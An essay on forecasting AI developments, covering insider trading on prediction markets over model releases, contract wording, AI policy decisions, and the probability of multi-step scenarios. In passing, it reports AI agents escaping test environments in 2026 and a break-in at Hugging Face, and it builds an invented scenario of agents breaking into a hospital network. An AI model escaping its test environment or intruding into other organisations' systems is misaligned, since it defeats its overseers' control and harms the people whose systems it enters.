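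The financial data platform Unusual Whales found evidence of a wider pattern, flagging 77 positions in 60 accounts as possibly based on information from inside OpenAI. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that these included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In one case, 13 accounts with no earlier activity, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser, bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date.

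A flagged position does not prove that the bettor had inside information. If thousands of people bet on launch dates, some will win big by luck, and an analyst who looks back for suspicious winners will find them. Luck is a poor explanation for the 13 new accounts, but their owners could have acted on a rumour instead of a company secret. OpenAI did dismiss an employee after an internal investigation concluded that the person had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets.

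In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket. The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, not a product release. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million (Grantham-Philips, 2026). According to the complaint, the engineer bet against Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump being the most-searched person when their prices were high, and bet on the singer d4vd when the price was near zero (Fortune, 2026).

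Some people in the prediction-market industry have defended informed trading because it makes prices more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said it is good that the platform gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know. Someone who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can profit by buying "yes" shares at any price below $1, which pushes the price towards $1, where everyone else can see it for free.

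The Google case suggests that insider trading can be slow to correct prices. If the allegations are true, somebody who knew the answer was betting hundreds of thousands of dollars while prices were still badly wrong. Insiders have a reason to trade quietly, because they make more money if the price doesn't move until they have finished buying. They also know much less about the distant future. In January 2026, OpenAI's employees could hardly have known that the government would ask for a limited preview in June. Inside information can therefore make prices much more accurate in the last few days, but it adds little to a forecast made a year ahead.

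When some customers already know whether a release is coming, other traders bear the cost. Suppose a trader offers both to buy and to sell a contract and thinks the chance of a release is 50%. One customer in ten knows the answer, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If a release is coming, 55 customers in 100 will buy, and if it isn't, 45 will. The trader should therefore raise the estimate to 55% when a customer wants to buy and lower it to 45% when a customer wants to sell. To avoid losing money on average, the trader has to charge at least 55 cents and pay at most 45. If one customer in five knows the answer, the gap between the two prices grows from 10 cents to 20.

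Ordinary bettors pay for that gap every time they trade, and some will stop trading. Insiders then make up a larger share of an even thinner market, so the gap has to widen again.

People who only read the prices can also be misled if they suspect that insiders are behind a move. In mid-August, the price for GPT-6 by the end of September fell 13.5 points in a day to 43%, according to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*. Prices then implied a 32% chance of a release in September and a 41% chance of one between October and December. Anyone who thought insiders had learned of a delay until after September would have been wrong, because OpenAI launched the model at the start of September.

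Release markets are also vulnerable because some insiders can change the outcome. A manager who has bet on 10 July could find a reason to delay a launch planned for the 9th, and the delay might barely affect the company. In March 2026, Polymarket published rules against betting by people who can influence the outcome and against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, also quotes the enforcement director of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, who called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to these markets.

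Employers were slower to act. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses about their policies, and few had explicit rules (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception and had recently updated its policy to clearly ban such bets.

Effective bans on insider trading would probably improve forecasts made a year ahead. They would make forecasts somewhat less accurate in the final days, when a company often announces the date anyway, but they might persuade more outsiders to trade in the months before.

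### When the wording decides the answer

On 14 August, Polymarket traders gave Astra a 40% chance of release by 15 September. At about the same time, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* showed a price of 21%. OpenAI then released a single model, GPT-6 Astra, that fitted both descriptions. The GPT-6 price may have meant very little, because people had traded only $10.64 in that contract and its buying and selling prices were 20 cents apart. If both prices are taken at face value, traders saw roughly an even chance that Astra would count as GPT-6.

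Rules about names can have odd results. Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 2, 2026?* would have counted a model called GPT-5.7 as GPT-5.6, but not one called GPT-6. It also counted coding and low-cost versions, which Polymarket's contract on new flagship models excluded. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) required a version number of at least 6.1 and the word "Astra" in the model's name or identifier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which reached ChatGPT's Chat tab in November, meets only the first requirement.

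Who has access can matter just as much. Under Polymarket's rules, an open waiting list counts as a public release but a closed test doesn't, so the contracts on GPT-5.6's release date were still trading on 1 July, five days after the preview began. If any use by outside customers had counted, the answer would have been 26 June instead of 9 July. A model can also become unavailable after its release. In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic suspend Claude Fable, and for two weeks "Has Anthropic released it?" and "Can the public use it?" had different answers.

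Even the deadline may be unclear. Orrery and Struct both listed an end date of 30 June for the contract on GPT-6's release by 30 September. For the 15 September contract, Orrery listed a closing time about 28 hours before the 11:59 pm Eastern Time deadline in the rules. Contracts are settled by their written rules, so a forecaster who reads only the title and price can lose despite predicting the release correctly.

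A question about what customers will be able to use avoids most of these problems. Here is an invented one for 2027:

> Will OpenAI give all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States access to a new general-purpose model between 1 January and 31 March 2027, Eastern Time? The model can have any name, but OpenAI must describe it as more capable overall than every model those subscribers could use on 31 December 2026. Access for selected partners does not count. One full day of access is enough, even if OpenAI later withdraws the model.

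The average gap of 69 days gives a starting probability of 73%. That is probably a little high, because some new models may not be more capable than the best one subscribers already have. A forecaster should also lower the estimate if OpenAI releases a model in late December, and raise it if the company has announced one for the new year.

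## Can a policy decision be given a probability?

Forecasters can put a probability on a policy decision, but their evidence depends heavily on how the decision comes about. A duty with a start date already in law will begin unless somebody stops it. A bill will fail unless many people act to pass it, while an executive order may need only one person's agreement.

| How the decision comes about | Example | Main evidence |
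|---|---|---|
| A law sets a date | EU AI Act duties due on 2 August 2026 | The law's text and any attempt to amend it |
| A legislature passes a bill | The failed 2025 ban on state AI laws | Past enactment rates, vote counts, the bill's route |
| One person or office decides | US executive orders on AI | Public statements, leaked drafts, past behaviour |
| Voters decide | Local measures on data centres | Polls and earlier votes on the same subject |
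| Governments have to agree | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mandates, negotiating positions, past meetings |

### Dates already in law

When the EU adopted its AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A forecaster can treat such a date as the default, so the chance that the rules start on time is 100% minus the chance that legislators change the date first. The chance of a change rose sharply on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would simplify the Act and postpone the high-risk rules.

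IAPP's *A view from Brussels* described the timetable at that stage as "clunky and uncertain", but the procedure was public. For the delay to work, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, had to agree on a text, adopt it formally and publish it before 2 August. Working back from that deadline, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) concluded on 2 April that negotiators probably needed a deal before June. Talks failed in April but succeeded in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By 22 June, publication in July was widely anticipated, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the law on 24 July and that it took effect three days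 later, six days before the deadline. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027.

Other duties began on 2 August as planned. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the start of enforcement for banned practices and for the obligations on general-purpose models, among others. The question of whether "the AI Act" would apply in August 2026 therefore had no single answer. The Commission can now fine the developers of general-purpose models, but that does little to predict whether it will fine anyone in 2027, which is up to its officials.

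Even the last steps of passing a law take time. After Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (Good Judgment Open, 2023) asked whether the text would appear in the EU's Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The 40 forecasters' final probability was 16%, and the text did not appear in time. But the Council had given its final approval on 21 May, which settled a different question on Metaculus, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021). The last estimate there was 30 May, nine days after the actual date. Forecasters could keep updating until the end, which makes the small error less impressive.

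### Bills

Members of the US Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills between January 2023 and January 2025, and 274 of them (about 1.7%) became law. Fewer than 40 of those became law in 2023, because Congress usually enacts far more bills in the second year of its two-year term than in the first.

The count understates how much proposed legislation becomes law, because legislators often fold one bill into another that has to pass, such as the budget or the annual defence bill. A base rate for AI bills alone rests on very few cases. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by 3 August 2026. That act, signed in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that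 substantively regulates*, which excluded laws of that kind, the crowd's final forecast for 2025 was 1%. No qualifying law was enacted that year, so the forecast was right, but a simple "no" would have been right too.

The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws shows that a provision can get much further than a base rate for bills implies. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* follows the attempt through Congress. In May, the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. This type of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes. But the Byrd rule limits such bills to provisions that affect the budget enough, and the Senate parliamentarian, an adviser on procedure, judges which ones do.

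Many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance, expected the parliamentarian to throw the ban out. One trader in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) reasoned similarly, writing that the bet was about whether the Senate would in effect end its 60-vote rule. But the parliamentarian let the ban stay. Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades who was by then lobbying against the ban, told Obsolete that even senators were surprised.

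The ban then failed for a different reason. On 30 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had reportedly reached a compromise. By the end of the day Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate approved it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). A forecaster who had relied on the Byrd rule was right about the outcome but wrong about its cause, and a Brier score doesn't measure that error. The lopsided vote also makes the outcome look more certain than it was a day earlier. Metaculus was little help because its question on the ban (2025) opened only on 30 June.

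Supporters tried again that autumn to add a ban to the defence bill. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* judged this unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without a ban. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) was a market on whether any federal law overriding state AI rules would pass by the end of the current Congress. It traded at 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026.

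Most of the fall from 38% to 24% may simply reflect the shorter time left for a law to pass. In November, about 13.5 months remained. If a law is equally likely to pass at any moment, 38% over 13.5 months becomes about 29% over the 9.6 months left in mid-March. Only the other five points need a separate explanation, such as the failure of the defence bill attempt. Even 24% is many times the base rate for a bill, partly because the question covers any bill that could carry such a provision, and its rules count narrow overrides and financial penalties for states that regulate.

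Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so a forecaster looking at 2027 has to start again. According to RMF24, a Polish broadcaster, *The Economist* expects AI regulation to be a priority for the Democrats after their large midterm victory. That is a good reason to set the probability above the base rate, but setting it far above is harder to justify, because Donald Trump can veto whatever the Democrats pass and the first year of a Congress produces few laws.

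### Decisions by one person

The Senate vote did not end the effort to restrain state AI laws. Trump announced an executive order on 8 December 2025 and signed it three days later, according to LexisNexis (2025). An order can move faster than a bill, but it can't do everything a bill can. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* explains that this one set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, exempted areas such as child safety, and left every state law in force until a judge rules otherwise. *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) says the order draws even more attention to Congress.

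The next order was harder to time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had worried officials in Washington since April 2026, and Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models in May. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he postponed the ceremony, then signed a different version on 2 June, less than two weeks later. The new version cut the government's pre-release review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), and the review was voluntary. A prediction made in April that Trump would sign an order on frontier models by the end of May would have been wrong by two days, and a prediction of a 90-day review would have been wrong about the order's content.

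Forecasters had been answering a related question all year. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts only measures that place at least one new safety requirement on a private AI developer or user. On a Manifold copy of the question, the price was 37% in January, when only three people had traded, and 26% in May. In late July, after the June order was signed, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 21%. The site listed the "watered down" order among the reasons to expect a no. A government that has just adopted a voluntary measure has less need to adopt a compulsory one soon afterwards, so government action on AI can lower the probability of the specific action a question asks about.

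The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, was also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Forecasting in December whether the six companies will do both things within four weeks is much easier than forecasting in September whether the Accord would lead to anything specific. It may still be difficult to tell whether they have done so, since a company could hire an auditor without announcing it.

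### Votes and international talks

A public vote has a fixed date, so only the result is uncertain. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In January of that year, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) predicted that many Democrats would campaign against AI and its infrastructure, but gave no probability.

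The 41 results are much weaker evidence than 41 independent tests. The votes all took place on one day during one national backlash, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. A forecaster who now assumes that nearly every town would vote the same way is probably overgeneralizing.

Public opinion also counts for more in a local vote than in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop all new AI data centres until Congress passed safety and labour protections. Traders in Manifold's *Will the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214) pass Congress* (2026) gave it an 8% chance of passing. Anyone forecasting "a moratorium on data centres" needs to know who would make the decision before consulting polls.

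International talks have the opposite problem from executive orders, because UN arms conferences normally work by consensus and one government can block a decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *k* times in *n* attempts, the estimated chance for the next attempt is:

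(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Thirteen years without an agreement gives 1/15, or about 7%. That is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out what negotiators were saying to one another. It is also much too high for a finished treaty in 2027, because experts now have two years to write the text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

### Forecasts that depend on an incident

Policy often follows a shock, and forecasters handle this with a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident next year. If it happens, there is a 50% chance of a new binding rule, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance:

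P(rule) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.035 = 18.5%

Adding ten percentage points to the 5% raises the total by seven points. Adding ten to the chance of an incident raises it by 4.5, and adding ten to the 50% raises it by three. That makes the 5% look like the input to worry about, but forecasters know it better than the others, since enactment rates and ordinary politics both keep it low. A fairer comparison moves each input across the range that a sensible person might defend. These ranges are invented:

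| Input | First guess | Defensible range | Chance of a rule across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 30% | 20–45% | 14–25% |
| Rule if there is an incident | 50% | 10–90% | 6.5–30.5% |
| Rule if there is no incident | 5% | 2–10% | 16–22% |

The 50% now matters most, and there is hardly any evidence for it. The obvious recent case is the AI agents' escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, and the Accord that followed was voluntary. If those escapes count as one incident with no binding rule, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one-in-three chance of a binding rule after the next incident. The full calculation starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and it gives a 90% range of 3% to 78%. Putting those two figures into the formula gives a total of 4% or 27%. Older cases from aviation or finance would narrow the range if a forecaster assumes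 that AI policy works the same way.

The inputs also depend on one another because they share a definition of "serious". If the summer's escapes qualify, another such incident in 2027 might have an 80% chance, but the chance of a binding rule after it might be only 15%. If an incident has to kill people to qualify, those figures might be 10% and 80%. If the chance of a rule without a serious incident stays at 5%, the total is 13% under the first definition and 12.5% under the second. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about which incidents are serious and still give nearly the same probability of a rule. They can also mistake their 15% and 80% for conflicting answers to the same question, when each figure assumes a different kind of incident.

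None of this shows that an incident causes a rule. Faster AI progress could make both more likely, in which case preventing the incident would reduce the chance of a rule by less than the formula implies.

### Reaction time

The 50% in the example also assumes that the government has time to act before the year ends, but reaction times vary widely. Trump signed the June 2026 order less than two months after the launch of Claude Mythos, the model that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) identifies as the source of concern in Washington. The EU took eight months just to postpone existing rules.

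Suppose the incident is equally likely at any point in the year, so that its chance within *t* months is 1 − 0.7^(t/12). If a rule takes two months, only an incident in the first ten months can lead to a rule by the end of the year. The chance of an incident in that period is 26%, and the chance of a rule falls from 18.5% to 17%. If a rule takes eight months, the incident has to happen by the end of April. The chance of that is 11%, and the chance of a rule falls to 10%.

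In a one-year forecast, how quickly policymakers respond to an incident can matter about as much as how likely the incident is. Speed also affects what kind of response to expect. An incident in the autumn of 2027 could bring voluntary guidance by December, but a binding rule for the whole industry usually has to go through a legislature or a lengthy agency procedure, so it would more likely come in 2028.

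### Forecasts that change the decision

People who can affect a policy also read forecasts about it. Cruz expected the parliamentarian to remove the 2025 ban on state AI laws, so he tied the ban to $500 million of new federal broadband money to give it a clearer link to the budget. The parliamentarian then allowed the revised ban, but the original forecast may have been sound for the earlier text.

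A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. A consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the industry's first aim was to make state legislators doubt that their laws would survive, so that they would not bother passing them. If legislators had believed that a federal ban was coming, the ban would have had much of its effect without passing. They mostly kept legislating, and New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of powerful models, that same June.

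Forecasters can allow for such reactions if they can estimate them. Suppose a bill would have a 60% chance if nobody published a forecast, and each ten points in a published forecast lead opponents to campaign hard enough to take four points off the real chance. Publishing 60% would reduce the chance to 36%, which makes the forecast wrong. The forecast *p* that remains correct after publication solves:

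p = 0.60 − 0.4p

The answer is about 43%. In practice nobody knows the 0.4, and for most published forecasts it is probably close to zero. According to Orrery, the price of one Polymarket contract on a US AI safety bill fell seven points in a day to 23%, when total trading in the contract was about $152. A senator probably wouldn't change plans over that. A vote count circulating among party leaders might change a senator's plans, but outsiders rarely see those counts.

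### What counts as regulation?

Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether the United States would adopt "meaningful AI regulation" during the year. By December the government had asked companies to submit models for voluntary review, made one company withdraw a model for two weeks, and signed an accord with voluntary commitments. One judge could reasonably say yes because AI companies changed what they did, while another could say no because Congress passed nothing.

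The RAND Forecasting Initiative spelled out what "substantively regulates" meant. A law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, research funding and new committees did not count. Polymarket's contract on an "AI safety bill" in 2025 was looser. According to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, the contract accepted any law that barred AI systems from certain uses. A trader might have argued that the TAKE IT DOWN Act qualified, but "yes" shares still ended up selling for a tenth of a cent.

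Sometimes a policy changes while people are betting on it. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) began as a simple question about the ban on state laws. After Cruz turned the ban into a condition for federal money, the market's creator had to decide how large a penalty would amount to a ban. The creator decided that the market would resolve to no if the penalty was $500 million per state or less, and suggested that $40 billion might count as a ban. The creator left the amounts in between undecided and warned that the bets could be cancelled if the result was too ambiguous. Traders then had to forecast the creator's judgement as well as the Senate's.

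Trump's June order caused similar trouble. More than three weeks after he signed it, Orrery's *The market moved* showed a price of 59% on whether he would order a federal review of AI model releases by 31 July. The price would have been near 100% if traders had agreed that a voluntary review counted, and probably much lower if they had agreed that it didn't. The same problem arose outside AI in 2025, when Trump created a national Bitcoin reserve out of coins the government had confiscated. The Defiant's *Polymarket Stalls on BTC Reserve Market Despite Trump's Executive Order* (2025) reports that the rules of a Polymarket contract on such a reserve excluded confiscated coins.

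A market's short title can leave out the hardest condition of a prediction. The State of AI Report's compilers had predicted that an executive order would ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on how they would grade themselves, shortened this to "an unconstitutional executive order", and in April 2026 traders gave it 82%. One trader cited the December order as the reason to buy. But the Supreme Court had not ruled, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records the grade as partial.

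### Are policy decisions more predictable than they look?

There is a good case that policy decisions are easier to forecast than AI model launches. AI companies can launch a model without warning, whereas legislatures publish their calendars, rules and usually drafts. The EU's delay could have failed at several points, but anybody could list those points in advance and see when each had passed. Because procedures are slow, a treaty or major statute that nobody has yet drafted will almost certainly not be in force a year later.

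Procedures are less informative about what people will choose. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 but by late November had not formally presented it to Governor Kathy Hochul, the step that starts the deadline for a decision. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), the crowd's forecast that it would become law by early February jumped from 31% to 59% in one day. Hochul signed it in December. Everyone could look up the procedure, but they needed to know the governor's intention. The parliamentarian's ruling on the ban on state laws is a worse case, because people with decades of experience of the procedure misjudged how it would apply.

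The forecasts with known outcomes don't settle whether a policy decision can be given a probability. Crowds gave 16% to early publication of the AI Act and 1% to a federal AI law, and neither happened. But these were final forecasts, and predicting that nothing will happen is a fairly reliable way to do well on policy questions, though it is of little use to a company that needs to know which rule will be the exception.

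For 2027, public procedures are probably most useful for deciding when to worry about a deadline. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are due to apply on 2 December, and legislators have already postponed them once. That postponement took 250 days from proposal to taking effect. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March. If it has not done so by April, companies that have been waiting to see whether they must comply should probably start preparing.

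## How likely is a whole scenario?

A scenario comes true only if all of its events happen. The chance of that, their joint probability, can't be higher than the chance of the least likely event. Scenario writers seldom state this probability, and readers tend to overestimate it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario for 2027 has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, their chances multiply:

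0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

A story made entirely of likely events therefore has a 17% chance. But the steps of an AI scenario are rarely independent, and without knowing how they are linked, an analyst can say only that the joint probability lies somewhere between 0 and 80%. It is 80% if the steps always happen or fail together. It is zero if their failures never overlap, because each step fails in 20% of possible futures and five such steps are enough to spoil every future. For *n* steps with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the limits are:

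max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

| Steps at 80% each | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 17% | 80% |

A common cause usually raises the joint probability. Suppose there is an even chance that AI capabilities grow fast in 2027. If they do, each of the eight steps has a 95% chance, and if they don't, each has 65%. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the whole story now has twice the chance it had before:

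0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 0.5 × 0.65⁸ ≈ 0.35

The scenario has a 66% chance if growth is fast and a 3% chance if it isn't, so evidence about the pace of growth helps an analyst far more than a better estimate for any one step. If the steps are independent, raising the probability of one step from 80% to 85% adds only one percentage point to the total.

Some steps in a scenario make each other less likely. OpenAI slowed its training when its agents escaped from a test in July 2026. A scenario in which agents escape in spring and the next model still arrives on time should therefore get a lower probability than the product of the two separate probabilities.

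Writers who build a story one step at a time, as the AI 2027 team did, can account for the links between steps by estimating how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. Those estimates can always be multiplied, and eight estimates of 80% give 17% again. The later estimates are hard to make, because the last one might be about what Congress would do after seven events that nobody has seen.

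### Why added detail persuades

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people break this basic rule of probability when a detail makes a description more typical of what they have in mind, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. One version of the problem, reproduced in Rapaport's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (2007), asks people to rank eight statements about her by probability. A shorter version asks only whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents chose the second, although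 it can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Another of the experiments rules out the explanation that some people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other rated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Each analyst saw only one statement, so nobody could read one as a contrast to the other. On average, the analysts gave the version with the invasion a higher probability, according to Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy*.

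A more charitable explanation for the analysts' estimates is also that mentioning Poland may have reminded them of a way for relations to break down. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low because nobody in it had thought of an invasion. Similarly, a reader who had never considered that a safety incident might lead to a pause in AI training has good reason to raise the probability of a pause after reading a scenario in which that happens. But the probability of a pause from any cause must still be at least as high as the probability of the whole scenario.

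Tversky and Kahneman also found that the mistake becomes much rarer when people think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A scenario team could therefore ask its experts to imagine 100 versions of 2027 and say in how many a company pauses training, then in how many of those the company's agents caused the pause.

### A dated AI story

Here is an invented scenario for 2027:

> In March, an AI company's agents break into a hospital's computer network during a test. The company pauses some of its training while it investigates.

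The table starts with the broadest claim in the story and adds one detail at a time. The probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Chance if everything above it is true | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company pauses some training in 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| It does so because its agents broke into another organisation | 50% | 40% |
| The organisation is a hospital | 10% | 4% |
| The break-in happens in March | 10% | 0.4% |

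The hospital and the month make the story easier to picture, but they cut its probability by a factor of 100. Few readers would call the scenario wrong if the agents broke into a water company in May instead. If any essential service counts (say 30%) and so does any month in the first half of the year (50%), the story has a 6% chance, 15 times that of the original version. Estimating the scenario's probability therefore requires first deciding how closely events have to match it.

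### The most likely path and the median date

A scenario can be unlikely and still be more likely than any other. In the example with eight independent steps, the scenario in which every step happens has a 17% chance, while a scenario in which only one particular step fails has about a 4% chance. But there are eight scenarios of the second kind, with a combined chance of 34%, so exactly one failure is twice as likely as none.

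Dates have a similar problem. The AI 2027 authors built their best-guess story around the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although their median dates were later. These invented figures show how the two can differ:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
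| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | – |

AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a little before it. The title of *AI 2027* makes it easy to confuse the two and read the story as a claim that AGI would probably arrive in 2027.

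Medians are also much easier to revise than a connected story. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. In the earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of what such an AI must be able to do, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, completed 80% of the time. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. If it doubles every seven months, the date moves forward by about eleven. The Q2.5 update then shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

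### Scenarios without probabilities

The UK Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, which it built by combining uncertainties. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. It also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future will include elements of each and could move from one to another.

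Because the scenarios overlap, leaving out the probabilities makes sense. If AI progress is slow until 2028 and then speeds up sharply, nobody could say which scenario had come true. Probabilities for the five scenarios would also not have to add up to 100%.

Forecasters could still assign probabilities to parts of the scenarios. The office sorts the scenarios by what AI can do in 2030: outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks, match most people at most of them, or outperform experts at virtually all. If each level had a precise test, forecasters could divide 100% among the three. The office also judges some outcomes likely, such as a few large companies continuing to dominate the most advanced AI. Policymakers therefore learn what to expect in most of the scenarios, without learning which scenario is most likely.

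### Probabilities for the pace of progress

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, the German appliedAI Institute's outlook for European decision-makers, assigns a 5% probability to a plateau in AI capabilities over 36 months, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to an accelerated pace. It calls these "projections" instead of scenarios because they differ only in how fast AI improves, and it leaves the reactions of governments and companies for later chapters. The three can therefore be treated as covering every outcome without overlap.

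The institute reached the numbers by what it calls structured judgement, looking at four drivers: new model designs and training methods, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It gave the plateau only 5% largely because all four would have to stall at once. But it also says the drivers are not independent, and the chance of all four stalling depends heavily on how closely they are linked. If they were independent, each would need a 47% chance of stalling to produce the 5%, but if they always stalled together, each would need only a 5% chance.

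Links between drivers make both extremes more likely. If AI that automates research speeds up everything else, disappointing research automation could also hold everything else back. The institute uses the speed-up argument to support its 45% for acceleration. It considers an outside shock, such as a major safety incident or a geopolitical disruption, the only plausible route to a plateau. That may be right, but disappointing research automation deserves equal attention as a possible cause.

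The projections are also hard to score. The appliedAI Institute says on its website that one of the three will "most closely describe" what happens, but it sets no numerical boundary between the recent pace and an accelerated one. It does list events that should make it reconsider. For example, a METR time horizon above 24 hours would point towards acceleration, and a major safety incident would point towards a plateau. On 6 August 2026, 16 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the website's probabilities were still 5%, 50% and 45%. The incident may not have met the institute's definition, or evidence in the other direction may have offset it.

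Readers can also apply the 45% too widely. The institute applies it to measures meant only for the accelerated projection, such as contingency plans for severe job losses. But its projections describe what AI can do, while job losses depend on how employers use AI. If acceleration led to severe job losses half the time, the chance of both would be 22.5%. The 45% also covers three years, not just the coming one. If an acceleration were equally likely to start at any point in that period, the chance of it starting in the first year would be 15%.

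### A share of votes or a probability?

The dispute over vote shares and probabilities mentioned at the start concerned the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and in the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it. Each description also covers science, the arts, driving and household robots. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel, voting at the end of 2030, would pick each description as "best matching" the progress AI had made by then.

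The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The original report presented these answers as the probabilities of the two scenarios.

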